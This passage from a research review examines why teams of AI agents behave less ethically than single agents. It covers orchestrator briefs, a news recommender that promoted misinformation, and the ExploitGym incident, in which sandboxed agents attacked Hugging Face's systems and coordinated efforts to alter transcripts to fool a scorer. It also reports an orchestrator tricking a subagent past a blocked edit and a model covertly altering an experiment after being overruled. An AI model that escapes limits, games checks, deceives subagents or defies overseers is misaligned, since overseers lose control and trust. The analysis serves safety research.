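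Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, although its teams and single agents had similar business scores under ordinary prompts. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both set-ups, and its single agents were at least as effective as its teams. GPT-5-mini's teams did worse at business because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Newer models have replaced all five models.

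An earlier workshop version was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* and claimed the effect across all settings. The later wording, "can be" instead of "are", fits the results better.

### A news recommender that promoted misinformation

The client asked for a program that picks 50 articles with more than 5 million views in total. At most 5 percent of them, or two articles, could contain misinformation. The researchers had given false articles more views on average so that no program could meet both targets.

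In one example, the single agent's documentation repeated the 5 percent limit. Its program ranked articles by

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk)

where risk is the program's estimate of how likely an article is to be misinformation. A popular false article with an engagement of 0.9 and a risk of 0.9 would score 0.33. A less popular honest one, with 0.6 and 0.1, would score 0.56 and rank higher.

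The team's program used a different formula and also put the highest scores first:

score = 0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

If the program's confidence in both articles is 0.9, the false one scores 0.90 and the honest one scores 0.34. Misinformation made up 44 of the team's 50 recommendations and 10 of the single agent's. The team's list had 4.1 million views and the single agent's had 2.7 million, so neither program met either target.

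Shen and colleagues explain that one agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation while another wrote code that did the opposite, and that neither could see the other's work. But the coding agents had access to the same files, so either could have opened what the other had written. Their separate contexts only made the contradiction easier to miss.

The formula is also poor evidence that the team put business first, because it contains no term for views. A program designed to attract readers would rank articles by how many people were likely to read them. This one gained views only because the researchers had made false articles popular. Putting the most suspicious articles first would make sense in a list for human moderators to check, so the coding agent may have confused ranking for moderators with ranking for readers, which would be a skill failure.

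The team's documentation also set the misinformation target at below 20 percent, when the client had asked for below 5. Shen and colleagues do not print the project manager's tickets for this run, so the change could have come from the manager or from the agent that wrote the documentation.

### Where the ethical limit was lost

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that when a ticket left out a constraint, the resulting work tended to leave it out too, and that the constraint lost this way was the ethical one. If they are right, the fault lies in the manager's briefs. The finished programs are consistent with this explanation. With Opus 4.1, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on the language model alone. But the researchers do not count how many tickets left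 out the limit on misinformation, and none of their experiments changed the tickets while keeping the rest of the team the same.

In other transcripts, the limit was lost after the tickets were written. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the proposal without comment.

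In the consultancy, agents with broad roles emailed objections to harmful plans. Agents with narrow roles ignored those emails and stopped writing to the objectors, so objections were missing when the communication director combined the results. Some objections got through, but they tended to add caveats or compliance paperwork to a harmful plan instead of stopping it.

A comparison of 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents each comes closest to testing whether managers' briefs were the main cause of lower ethics scores. Some consultancies had a hierarchy, some had a central hub, and others were flat or had random connections. If the briefs were the main cause, flat teams should have scored much higher on ethics. Hierarchies and hubs did score slightly lower on both ethics and business, but structure made little difference overall. This is evidence against managers' briefs as the main cause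 in the consultancies, but it doesn't rule out the project manager's briefs in the software team. Even the flat consultancies had agents with narrow roles, so the comparison doesn't rule out narrow roles as a cause either.

*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* also points to roles as a possible cause. Its author ran the same scenario with a team and with a single agent, and only the team drifted into a false account of its own affairs. The author guesses that agents tend not to go beyond the job descriptions in their prompts.

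*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, concludes from the small effect of structure that changes to orchestration alone cannot fix the problem. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because nobody tested better briefs. Shen and colleagues list as a contribution the finding that simple forms of review do not close the gap, but they report no experiment on this and recommend it as future work. A direct test of better briefs would give the same coding agents the manager's tickets with and without the client's limit attached, and compare the resulting programs.

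### Groups without an orchestrator

Groups of models can become more tolerant of harm even without a brief from an orchestrator. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and in discussions between two or three agents. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group than alone. Some groups shifted because they became less sensitive to moral norms, others because they became more impartial.

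A team therefore differs from a single agent in at least two ways. It has briefs, and its members influence each other. If the team behaves worse, either could be the cause. Discussion is a plausible explanation in the consultancy, where agents exchanged emails at every turn, but less plausible in the software team, whose coding agents exchanged only approvals. The dilemmas also involve harming one person to benefit more people, and a model that accepts this might not accept harming someone for a client's profit.

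Two studies of larger groups suggest that such shifts also occur outside moral dilemmas. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) finds, in simulations of how opinions spread, that conformity can lead individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that the effect depends on group size in unexpected ways.

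To tell whether a brief is to blame, researchers would want a control group in which every agent receives the user's full request and then discusses it with the others. If that group also accepts more harm than a single agent does, better briefs would not be enough to prevent the extra harm.

An agent working alone can also act without restraint. In a small simulation, Claude Sonnet 4 had to keep ten people alive after a plane crash, either as one agent or as a team of three. The single agent took command and imposed a hierarchy on the survivors. The teams were less consistent, sometimes leaving a decision to the survivors and sometimes presenting control over them as help. Each version was run only three times, and the prompt may have encouraged the single agent to act without consulting anyone, so the difference may be due to chance or to the prompt.

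### An assigned goal or one of the model's own

The users in Shen and colleagues' experiments asked for profit, so the results don't show that orchestrators put profit ahead of what users want. They are closer to overweighting of an assigned goal, where an agent gives one of the user's goals more weight than the conditions that limit it.

The loan task fits even that description poorly. The bank asked the consultancy to target its most profitable customers, and the objection came from Anthropic's constitution. The team followed the client's request more closely than the single agent that refused it, but lost a priority that the developer had intended the model to have.

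In the news task, the client set both aims but did not present them equally. The client asked for the "absolute highest" number of views and promised $5,000 for every additional 50,000, but mentioned only unspecified penalties for misinformation. Since no program could meet both targets, each program shows how an agent or a team traded one target for the other, but not whether that trade-off came from the model or from the wording of the request.

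Some other results fit overweighting better than a fixed aim. Opus 4.1's consultancies moved further towards business when Shen and colleagues wrote prompts telling agents to ignore ethics, and the ethics score rose when a larger share of agents had ordinary prompts. The balance thus depended on what the agents had been told. Two gaps also nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, which suggests that training can correct the problem, although training might remove either a model's own priority or a habit of overweighting.

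In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave the models an incentive to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", which led to excessive role-play and goal-seeking.

Reversing the goals would separate the two explanations better. The client could ask for the lowest possible share of misinformation and require a minimum number of views. An orchestrator that overweights whatever goal it receives should then sacrifice views. If the orchestrator still sacrificed accuracy for views in briefs for many different products, it would be much more likely that it favors views regardless of the goal it receives.

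### What a hidden orchestrator wrote in private

Another approach is to examine what an orchestrator writes in private. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports 365 simulations with groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Each agent could speak to the group, whisper to particular members, or write a private monologue.

The groups had one of three structures. In the first, every agent knew who the leader was, and the leader shared summaries under its own name. In the second, an orchestrator edited and redistributed messages at fixed turns. The other agents did not know it existed and saw its interventions as "Team policy has been updated". The third had no leader. In half of the conditions, every agent's prompt also included a long set of ethical instructions.

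In 180 runs, the agents lived in a facility that made increasingly coercive demands and finally told them to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 runs and none in 60. The orchestrator did not divide either job into parts or write briefs, so the study concerns hidden influence over a group more than delegation.

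Fukui's main measure for the first scenario was a dissociation index:

DI = z(monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Each z measures how far a run is from the average of all runs, in standard deviations. Under the long ethical instructions, groups with a hidden orchestrator averaged 0.65 on this index and groups with a visible leader averaged −0.34. Monologue made up 43.7 percent of the hidden orchestrators' actions, compared with 11.2 percent for the other agents in their groups and 21.5 percent for visible leaders. In the software reviews, every group found at least one planted error by Fukui's count, whatever its structure. He concludes that hidden orchestration distorts the agents' internal states in ways that a test of their output would miss.

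A simpler explanation for the orchestrators' monologues is their prompt, which said "Your statements are not directly visible to members" and so gave them less reason to speak in public. This also affects the index. Agents in groups with hidden orchestrators used slightly fewer protective words than those in groups with visible leaders, which lowers the index, and the difference in the index between the two kinds of group grew when Fukui removed sexual words from the formula. The difference must therefore come from the amount of monologue. If all five agents acted about equally often, roughly half of the extra monologue came from the one agent whose prompt discouraged public speech.

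The prompt does not explain why the other agents in those groups also wrote more monologue than agents in groups without a leader (11.2 percent compared with 6.1 percent). Unexplained policy updates may have given them more to think about. That would be an effect of hidden orchestration, but a larger share of private text is not evidence of clinical dissociation. The agents were also playing characters in a frightening story, so the fear they expressed may belong to the role. Fukui acknowledges that nobody has systematically checked whether his keywords track the processes they are meant to measure, and he calls this the measures' most significant limitation.

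The perfect score on the software reviews is doubtful too, because all 60 reviews of the specification without planted errors also contained at least one of the keywords that Fukui used to detect errors. The agents probably did find two of the three errors, since words linked to those two were much more common when the errors were present. But the monologues and the software reviews came from different tasks, so the study does not show agents in a distorted state doing flawless work.

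Fukui registered his hypotheses before the analysis but after he had collected the data on the coercive facility. They did not include the comparison between hidden orchestrators and the rest of their groups, which gave the largest effect in the study. A replication could give visible leaders a private channel and the same sentence about who can see their statements. If hidden orchestrators still wrote much more monologue, the prompt could not fully explain the difference. Even then, the amount of private writing would not show what an orchestrator is trying to achieve. Researchers would have to look in the monologues for an aim that the orchestrator also pursued when it edited the group's messages.

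## Incident reports and developers' own assessments

In the experiments so far, researchers set up the conflict between aims themselves. Incident reports could show whether an orchestrator ever passes an aim of its own to subagents when nobody has arranged the conflict. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described incidents in detail in 2026, but none of those is a clear case. The closest are an agent that made itself coordinator on an unauthorized message board and a Claude model that set out to trick one of its subagents.

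### Incidents with a single agent

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each involved a single Claude instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models had no subagents, so there were no instructions to subagents to examine.

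Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs, for similar cases and found none of comparable severity. But Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts in which the first stage of the search had found signs of internet access. A brief that left out a hotel guest's price limit would normally contain no such sign, so the search provides little evidence about briefs.

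### Peers on a message board

Agents communicated far more in the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. Some agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

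OpenAI started each agent separately, without an orchestrator, gave each its own task and instructions, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other notes on a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents had begun leaving such notes in May, when an agent that was missing a file during training asked others to upload it.

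These agents were peers, but some of them soon began to direct others. One had the same task as the agent that started the board but much more budget left. It took over that agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often delegated parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

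Some of its instructions were well written, although the work they described was outside the agents' assigned tasks. It split one job between itself and two other agents, specified which part each should take, and asked them to avoid duplicate work. In another assignment, it asked for a connection to be checked, noted that the connection probably did not exist, and asked to hear about negative results too.

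The messages were also extremely short, mostly strings of abbreviations, yet other agents often acted on them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared unstated background because they ran on the same or similar models and had the same or similar tasks. An ordinary subagent doesn't start with its orchestrator's task in its context, so it needs a fuller brief.

### Whose aim the coordinator served

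The coordinator's assignments tended to favor its own interest. Agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used a shortcut to get the answer. The coordinator had already seen an answer obtained that way, so it would have benefited from a way to alter transcripts. More than 15 percent of its assignments concerned altering them, a somewhat larger share than in the board's activity overall.

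This resembles an imposed priority, but the evidence is thin. Wijk and colleagues give no exact share for the rest of the board, and they relied on a model to sort the messages. Many other agents were in the same position as the coordinator and had the same aim. Agents with impossible tasks had it before they found the board, so the assignments mostly organized an aim that the recipients already shared. The coordinator's aim also came from its task. It pursued a passing score by means the task ruled out, which is closer to overweighting an assigned goal.

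The agents' stated reasons support this reading. A model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour for joining and could give each one several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
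| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, but they conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. These descriptions are compatible, since an agent can pursue a passing score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test.

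The agents feared a check that did not exist. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test never had a scorer read the transcripts, and the agents had taken the idea from a paper about the benchmark. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the board's activity was about finding ways around this check. The founder had passed the belief on to the coordinator as a fact, and the coordinator based its assignments on it. The assignments therefore contained an added assumption, like GPT-5's brief about a song that should have been a novel, but here hundreds of agents acted on it.

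### Assignments that agents could have refused

In this case, each agent's own instructions said it could use only the specified flaw, whereas subagents often break a user's condition because nobody passed it on. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but more than 90 percent of the 533 already active on the board joined anyway. One noted that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Attaching the original request to every assignment would probably have changed little, because the agents already had it.

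Agents also used the board to pressure one another. The coordinator had some agents recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets, for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. When one agent hesitated to run such an experiment, another told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of agents, and that it should honor its commitment. The reluctant agent had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective." It seems to have given in, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

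These requests conflicted with what OpenAI had asked the recipients to do. That makes them stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary brief would be, because a normal subagent has no other task for a brief to conflict with. Agents could also influence each other toward restraint. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

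Training may explain some of this deference. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI says the research model's training overlapped with the period when the earlier message board was in use. Nobody has yet shown that either caused the agents to accept assignments. If training did teach them to treat a peer's message as an instruction, the same habit could make a subagent less likely to question a bad brief.

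### System cards and a tricked subagent

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two multi-agent set-ups, both for web research and both among the capability tests. The alignment assessment has headings on subjects such as reward hacking, sabotage and misrepresented tool results, but none on how the model instructs subagents.

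Anthropic reports in the card that Opus 4.6 was at times overly agentic in coding and computer use and took risky actions without first asking the user. An orchestrator with this tendency might also leave a user's instruction such as "ask me before booking" out of a subagent's brief. This is a guess, because a model's own actions don't show what it would tell another agent to do.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly describes a case in which a misconfigured harness prevented the main agent from editing a file. The agent asked subagents to make the edit, but they refused because it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. The main agent then planned, in its own words, to "trick" a subagent, and it persuaded one to make the edit.

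The orchestrator planned the deception and it worked, so neither a lack of skill nor forgetting what the subagent could see explains this failure. It is less clear whether the orchestrator had an aim of its own. The misconfiguration may have blocked an edit that the user wanted, in which case the orchestrator was pursuing the user's goal by illegitimate means. Settling this would require the user's request and the message that persuaded the subagent. A single episode also cannot show how often such deception happens.

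### A motive without a brief

A model in a simulation can act against its instructions for reasons the user did not give it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each model in a fictional AI laboratory where the team had overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment or its files and presented the work as legitimate in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 combined runs.

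The researchers wrote the objection into the history in the model's files and messages, so the scenario supplied part of the motive. They also deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and another model. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The result makes it more plausible in principle that an orchestrator would impose its own priority on a subagent, but Gemini changed the work directly and did not need to pass its aim to a subagent.

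The method is still useful for briefs. To judge whether the model had made a mistake or acted on a motive, Lynch and colleagues considered what it appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behavior changed in similar runs. They treated the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect why the model acted.

### Why the absence of a case is weak evidence

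Incidents usually become public because they harm someone outside the company or set off an alarm, and a slanted brief might do neither. Companies also seldom publish ordinary briefs, and most users never see the ones written on their behalf, so we should expect few published cases whether imposed priorities are common, rare or nonexistent.

The cases that do become public are also unusual. The ExploitGym agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be exploited through the specified flaw. Impossible tasks gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. An orchestrator with a simple task, such as finding a hotel, has much less reason to cheat, so the incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary instructions fail.

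Even investigators with good access have trouble reading records on this scale. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed subagents. The Sol agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One suggested that a deceptive act was less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it.

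GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, so it may have shared the blind spots or priorities of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### What developers would have to log and release

A developer could make the question answerable by keeping the user's request, every brief and the orchestrator's reasoning together, along with what the orchestrator could see at the time:

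| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's full request, including later messages | Whether the brief departs from it |
| The operator's standing instructions | Whether the operator set the priority |
| The orchestrator's context when it wrote the brief, including any summary | Whether a condition was already missing |
| Every brief, including those in successful runs | Whether departures lean in one direction |
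| The orchestrator's reasoning | Whether it noticed a condition or recognized a guess |
| The subagents' tools, actions and replies | Whether the departure affected the result |

A model's stated reasoning would not be enough to establish why it acted as it did. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims from Claude's statements alone. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. A developer could likewise rerun an orchestrator from just before it writes a brief, for instance to compare a condition that obstructs a booking with one that doesn't.

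The sample should include ordinary successful runs, chosen at random. If reviewers checked 300 briefs from such runs and found no imposed priority, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3 percent, using Lynch and colleagues' method for 95 percent intervals. With 20 briefs, it could be as high as 16 percent. These figures assume that the reviewers would recognize every case, so some of the briefs should contain planted faults to test whether they do.

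Users' requests are often private, but a developer could use invented requests or volunteers' requests instead. Full records can sometimes be published. Lynch and colleagues released all the transcripts of their simulations, and Anthropic released one transcript from its incidents. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so outsiders can check much less than the investigators could.

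The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced a behavior. For a slanted brief, they would need to check whether training had rewarded similar briefs, which they could learn only from the developer's own records.
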